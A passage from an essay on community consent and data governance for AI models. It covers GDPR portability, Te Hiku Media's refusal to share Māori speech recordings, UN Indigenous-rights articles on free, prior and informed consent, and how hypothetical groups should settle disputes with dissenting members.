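Her statement that users cannot move their context to a rival is already too strong. *Portable AI, fixed chokepoints* (2026), a blog post, reports that Google introduced tools in March 2026 for importing chat history and profile information into its Gemini assistant. The post describes them as welcome but argues that the companies keep control at other points. A company can also withdraw such a tool whenever it likes, so users gain some convenience but no immunity from the company's decisions.

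Article 20 of the GDPR creates a right to data portability. People can obtain the personal data they have given an organisation, in a commonly used, machine-readable format, and pass it to another organisation. The right applies when the organisation processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract, so it could cover the neighbour's conversations with a commercial assistant. It does not apply to processing that a public body needs for its official tasks, which would normally include the hardship payments. It also does not clearly cover conclusions about him that the model has generated.

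A community that leaves a shared system can use its conversations and written instructions with another model, because any language model can read text. But adapters and steering vectors work only with the model they were made for. A community that wants to be able to leave should keep its training examples and pairs of contrasting texts, so that it can make adapters and vectors for a new model.

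A personal history also contains information about other people. If the neighbour has asked the model about his sister's illness, moving his conversations to an American company gives that company information about her. He could remove those passages first, or the export tool could let him choose which conversations to take. His old provider would still have its copy unless he also asked it to delete the conversations.

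The woman who applied on paper gains almost nothing from portability. She has no conversations to export, and only one office can grant the payment, so she still has to find a caseworker there who will read her form.

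## When a group refuses and its members disagree

A caseworker needs only the woman's answer to honour her refusal. A community's decision to refuse or join, however, can also bind members who would have chosen differently. The best-known collective refusal in this field concerns te reo, the Māori language, and it began with people eagerly contributing their voices.

### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a non-profit radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five iwi. It wanted to publish interviews with elderly native speakers alongside transcripts, but few people knew the language well enough to transcribe them. Software could do the work, but training it required speech that someone had already transcribed.

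Te Hiku's staff solved this by first choosing sentences that covered the sounds of the language, then asking people to read them aloud, which even learners could do. According to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), they offered 5,000 dollars to the group that sent in the most recordings, and contacted dance troupes, canoe-racing teams and every other Māori community group they could find. In ten days in 2018, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings totaling 310 hours, or about seven minutes per person. One educator, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases. She recalls that Te Hiku promised to look after the recordings as kaitiaki, or guardian, while speakers still owned their audio.

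The Spinoff reports that companies soon wanted the recordings too, and Te Hiku refused. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, objected to buying the language back as a service from "the very people that beat that language out of our mouths". From 1867, New Zealand's Native Schools taught only in English, and some beat children for speaking te reo. The share of Māori who spoke it later fell from 90 to 12 per cent within a generation.

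Te Hiku also refused to publish the data for anyone to use. Its account, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology, so free release would mainly help people who already have those resources. This is a good argument against unconditional release, but withholding the data also has a drawback. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, notes that a community can build excellent speech tools and still be unable to put them on everyone's phone. Jones expects that Te Hiku will eventually have to work with large companies.

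Under the Kaitiakitanga License, an organisation gets access only if it respects Māori values, stays within the speakers' consent and passes any benefits back to Māori. According to Kukutai (2024), the licence for Te Hiku's language software forbids using the software for surveillance or tracking, or to build collections of Māori text and speech. Te Hiku's pronunciation app, Rongo, processes recordings on the user's device. According to Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License*, users who choose to share their recordings appoint Te Hiku as guardian of the recordings and the app's scores for them.

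By 2022 no other organisation had used the licence, and it was unclear whether anyone could enforce it. A licence also binds only those who need the licensed material. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*). OpenAI's own list of this audio includes roughly 1,400 hours labelled as Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku collected. Te Hiku's refusal therefore protected its own collection and its speakers' trust, but could not keep the language out of other people's models.

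Te Hiku has built several tools with the recordings. Its first speech recogniser was 86 per cent accurate. A later one, built with software from the chip company Nvidia, reached 92 per cent, according to Lee's post for the company, *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. If the two tests were comparable, errors fell by more than 40 per cent. Te Hiku also runs Kaituhi, an automatic transcription tool, and Papa Reo, a platform that lets others use its software. A researcher in the Cook Islands used the Māori data as a base for a model of a related language. The model reached about 70 per cent accuracy with only tens of hours of new recordings.

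### Refusing digitisation altogether

Te Hiku refused companies but not technology. Smart and colleagues cite research on communities that have asked outsiders, for reasons based in their own culture, not to digitise their language at all. Leaders of Cochiti Pueblo in New Mexico chose to teach their language only through speech, without writing it down, which leaves little for a language model to learn from.

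A group's request to withhold something is much weaker once others have published it. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to take down its article on palawa kani, a language that Aboriginal people have reconstructed from records of several lost ones. The foundation refused because copyright does not cover a whole language. It was right about copyright, and an encyclopedia should be free to report that a language exists, but neither point settles whether a developer should train a model to speak it.

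In October 2025, Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of the Data Iwi Leaders Group, published a framework that mostly sets conditions for using AI instead of rejecting it. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) lists regular checks for bias, clear accountability, openness about algorithms, and the ability to leave or change a system that turns out to be prejudiced. The framework also recommends an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms that agencies use. Kirikowhai Mikaere, its lead technician, says people have provided data without permitting its use in AI development, and should know to ask for prior consent.

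A right to leave a system because it is prejudiced is narrower than a right to leave for any reason. C objects to a model reciting its songs even if the model recites them perfectly and treats C's members fairly, so C would need a right to refuse that does not depend on proving harm.

Any such right also depends on agencies knowing what they hold, because they cannot ask for consent to use data they do not know they have. Taiuru told Te Ao Māori News that for 12 years agencies and companies have claimed to have no Māori data because they never labelled any that way. He says some of them hold DNA samples, perhaps 15 per cent of which come from Māori.

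### Free, prior and informed consent

The standard behind Mikaere's advice comes from the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Consent is free if nobody uses pressure or threats to get it, prior if it comes before the decision with enough time to discuss it, and informed if the people understand the likely consequences. For a language model, "prior" has to mean before training, not just before launch. If an operator threatened to remove C's health line unless C contributed its songs, C's consent would not be free.

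Four articles matter most here:

| Article | What it provides | What it could mean for C, if C is an Indigenous people |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Peoples take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures | C chooses who speaks for it |
| 19 | States consult and cooperate in good faith, through a people's own institutions, to obtain consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect it | A ministry seeks C's consent before adopting the model in C's schools |
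| 31 | Peoples may maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage, including oral traditions, and their intellectual property over it; states help protect this right | C controls its funeral songs |
| 32 | Peoples set priorities for their lands and resources, and states seek consent before approving projects that affect them | The state seeks C's consent before approving a data centre that draws on C's water |

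Article 31 comes closest to covering C's songs, but it contains no consent procedure. Article 19 has one, but it applies to measures taken by states, not to a private company's training run. Article 11 partly helps, because it requires states to provide redress for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property taken without free, prior and informed consent. But redress comes only after someone has taken the songs, when a developer may no longer be able to remove them.

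A group has a veto if its consent is required, but not if it only has to be consulted. Articles 19 and 32 of the Declaration fall between the two. They require states to consult "in order to obtain" consent, and lawyers disagree about what follows when states fail to get it. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, argued in 2009 that Article 19 gives no general veto, but that consent becomes more important the more seriously a measure affects a people. The Declaration requires consent outright in only a few cases, such as moving a people off its land. By Anaya's reasoning, training a model on restricted songs should be close to those cases, since nobody can reliably undo it.

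The Declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, so it does not bind states by itself. It passed by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The four opponents were Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which have all since endorsed it. Canada went furthest, passing an act in 2021 that commits the federal government to making its laws consistent with the Declaration.

Treaties can create firmer duties. In 2009 the UN Human Rights Committee considered the case of Ángela Poma Poma, an Aymara herder whose pastures dried out after Peru diverted the water. The committee decided that effective participation requires a minority's free, prior and informed consent, not just consultation, when a state's measures substantially harm economic activities important to the minority's culture. It based this on Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that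 most states have joined. States have a duty to take the committee's findings seriously, but many do not treat them as binding judgments.

In New Zealand, the Human Rights Commission has also relied on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the Crown. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Commission calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti focus to AI*, the commission's senior adviser Sophie Bradwell-Pollack said the treaty's obligations apply whether an official uses paper or a computer. The commission can make recommendations, but it is up to the government to act on them.

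### Congregations, unions and speakers of a dialect

Indigenous peoples base their claim on self-determination and on having governed themselves before a state took control. Other groups have no such basis, though some have a related claim on narrower grounds.

Article 27 of the Covenant protects the right of people who belong to ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities to enjoy their culture, practise their religion and use their language together with other members of their group. A congregation from a religious minority could therefore argue that a state-run model must not be trained on its private rites. But the right belongs to the members as individuals, so it gives the congregation's minister no general authority over what they say about their faith.

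A union's authority comes from representing people at work. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the film studios bars the studios from requiring a writer to use AI software. The guild won this term because its members had stopped working for almost five months. A union can refuse effectively on matters it bargains over, but it has no comparable claim to its members' family stories.

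Speakers of a dialect may have a strong interest but no institution that can act on it. Te Ao Māori News' *Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa’s first Indigenous Tech Summit* (2026) quotes the author Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes, who fears that large companies are standardising te reo and erasing the differences between iwi. Refusing is one response. Researchers at the University of Waikato instead built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, using about 2,200 sentences recorded by a respected language expert. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026) reports that the project drew on unrestricted funding from Google. Te Hiku's refusal to share its recordings did not prevent another Māori group from making a different arrangement for its own dialect.

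New Zealand Sign Language has an official board, which gives its users a clearer voice. About 25,000 people use the language, and not all of them are Deaf. In Te Ao Māori News' *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (2026), the board states that signing in public does not amount to consent for a person's language, image or movements to be used in AI training. This claim is sound against a company that copies videos of signers. It would be much weaker against a Deaf woman who wants to give a developer film of her own ordinary signing, because nothing in the film belongs to the group in the way that C's songs belong to C.

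### When a member disagrees with the group

A group and any one of its members can each want to take part or stay out:

| | The member wants to take part | The member wants to stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **The group has joined** | They agree | A member of B wants to leave the model |
| **The group has refused** | A member of C wants to give it the songs | They agree |

When a group and one of its members disagree, whoever the material belongs to should decide. C should decide about the songs, and each person about their own voice. A recording of someone singing a restricted song therefore needs permission from both C and the singer.

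**A member of C who wants to give.** Five of C's members voted to let the model recite the songs. Suppose one of them, a young musician, wants to record every song for it. The keepers are old, many of C's young people have moved away, and he thinks the songs will disappear unless somebody acts. Te Hiku's experience supports part of his argument. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* warns that people who withhold knowledge to protect it may also keep it from their own descendants.

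His plan would still make an irreversible decision for the other 99 members. C could address his concern by recording the songs now and storing them in an encrypted archive whose keys it holds. A later generation could still choose to put them in a model. If the keepers object even to a recording, C's members have to settle the matter among themselves, because an outsider cannot judge whether a song should outlive its keepers.

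Australian courts have dealt with both sides of this problem. In 1976 a court in the Northern Territory stopped the sale there of an anthropologist's book because it revealed religious secrets that Pitjantjatjara men had told him in confidence decades earlier. In 1998 the Federal Court found that John Bulun Bulun owned the copyright in a painting that drew on his clan's ritual knowledge, but owed the clan a duty not to exploit the painting in a way that broke its customary law. If other courts took the same view, the musician could own his performance and still have no right to license it against C's wishes.

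C's authority over him has limits, too. In *Kitok v. Sweden* (1988), a Sámi man challenged his exclusion from reindeer herding. The Human Rights Committee asked whether this restriction on one member of a minority had a reasonable and objective justification and was necessary for the group's survival and welfare. It accepted the restriction, though with some doubt. A ban on giving the restricted songs to a model could plausibly pass that test, but a ban on giving it songs C's member wrote himself, or an account of how the elders treated him, should fail.

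Suppose B voted to join by 220 to 80, and one of the 80 discovers that B has contributed his health records and recordings of his voice, and wants them removed. The vote gave B authority to contribute its common teaching, but not his voice or his medical history. The operator should remove them, and B should pay for retraining its module because it included his data without asking him. If he had agreed at first and later changed his mind, it would be reasonable to make him wait for the next scheduled version.

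He cannot demand that B withdraw its teaching, and he may have to keep paying his share of the cost. B owes 3,000 dollars a year for the shared machines, or 10 dollars for each of its 300 members. If all 80 opponents stopped paying, the other 220 members would owe 13.64 dollars each. B could charge everyone, as a village charges all its residents for a hall that some never enter, but charging extra to those who refuse the model would penalize them for refusing.

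### Leaving, staying and speaking up

One objection to all these protections is that an unhappy member can leave the community. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas develops this idea in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), arguing that a group's authority rests on its members' acquiescence and that the state should not make groups adopt liberal values as long as people are free to leave them. A member may lose a great deal by leaving, but in his view that loss does not by itself make the person unfree.

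People who leave a group can lose everything they have. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's Supreme Court ruled against former members of a Hutterite colony, a religious community that holds all property in common. The colony had expelled them after they joined another church, and the court held that they had no claim to a share of its assets.

The member of B would have to give up his community to remove his voice from the model. He should be able to leave the model and remain a full member of B. The freedom to leave is also a weak defence of C's refusal. If C's authority over the musician came only from his membership, he could resign and then hand over the songs. C needs a reason that still holds after he leaves, such as the keepers having taught him in confidence.

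In *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002), the feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued against relying on exit because girls and women in strongly patriarchal groups often have the best reasons to leave and the least ability to do so. They may have less schooling, marry young, and be raised to think leaving is unthinkable. Those who leave may also lose a culture and family they love, and nobody should have to give those up to obtain basic rights. If a young woman in B depends on her husband's family for a home, her staying is not evidence that she agreed to share her medical records.

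The same inequality can affect who keeps secrets from whom. Part of the Pitjantjatjara men's complaint was that women, children and uninitiated men might read the book. If C's songs were closed to its own women, a rule that protected C from outsiders would also enforce a division within C. Okin's argument is a reason to ask C's women privately what they think, but not to assume they want the restriction lifted.

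Kukathas's best reply is that governments have often done terrible things in the name of rescuing people from their own culture, as in New Zealand's Native Schools. But a model's operator can protect the woman in B without giving the state any power to reform B. The operator can accept her refusal directly, without asking or telling B's leaders. In a community of 300, the leaders may still notice that her name is missing from a list of contributors, so the operator should also avoid publishing one.

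The economist Albert Hirschman compared leaving an organisation with speaking up in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He observed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organisation, which then loses the people most likely to complain. This happened to Nigeria's railway when dissatisfied customers could send their goods by lorry. Loyalty can keep people in an organisation long enough to try to change it, and their complaints carry more weight if they could credibly threaten to leave.

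This could happen to B's model. Suppose a proposal to let the model speak more freely about B's dead has 160 supporters and 140 opponents. If 40 of the opponents leave the model and lose their votes, support rises from 53 to 62 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Hirschman also noted that people cannot fully leave something that continues to affect them. Parents who move a child to a private school still live among people educated in state schools. The 40 members would still live with a model that describes their dead, so they should keep their votes on how it does so.

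### Belonging to two communities

A person may have to satisfy more than one group. Turi Māori are both Deaf and Māori, and a Māori Deaf-led group, Te Rōpū Kaitiaki, advises on their sign language. A Turi Māori signer who records a traditional story may need to consider her iwi's authority over the story as well as the Deaf community's concern about how developers use the signs.

Letting the stricter community always prevail would block a great deal if every group had a say on everything. If each group refused one request in five, independently of the others, someone in two groups would face a refusal 36 per cent of the time, and someone in five groups 67 per cent. A group's refusal should therefore count only if it has authority over the material itself. A woman who belongs to both B and C needs C's permission to contribute its songs and B's to contribute its private teaching. She needs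 neither group's permission to contribute a story about her own childhood, unless it reveals something one of them restricts.

### Who may speak for a group

A developer can exploit uncertainty about who represents a group. In 2006 Mapuche leaders tried to take Microsoft to court for translating Windows into their language, Mapudungun, without their permission. Microsoft had worked with the Chilean government, but a government's agreement does not replace a people's consent under Article 18. Neither does the agreement of a few friendly individuals chosen by the developer. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how the British Empire ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs and used their authority to make its own rule look legitimate.

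Even a trusted representative can have interests of its own. When Te Hiku spoke out against Lionbridge, an American company that had sought recordings from Māori speakers, Taiuru praised Te Hiku's work but noted that it had a conflict of interest. Te Hiku also collects recordings and builds speech tools. This conflict does not make its criticism wrong, and an organisation with no stake in the language would probably know less about it. But a representative that also develops products should disclose its interest, and the speakers should be able to replace it.

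It can also be unclear which level of the group should decide. A funeral song may belong to one family, a hapū or a whole iwi, and a licence from the wrong one is invalid. C should therefore record who holds each song before a developer asks for a licence.

Members who live in the home region may also decide for many who live elsewhere. In 2013, elders and other native speakers met at a marae in the Far North and passed the resolutions that set the direction of Te Hiku's digital work. About 84 per cent of the iwi members live outside the region. An online vote would have included them, but it could have let people who seldom hear the local dialect outvote those who speak it every day. C could let the keepers retain their veto over the songs and have all its members, wherever they live, vote on who becomes a keeper.
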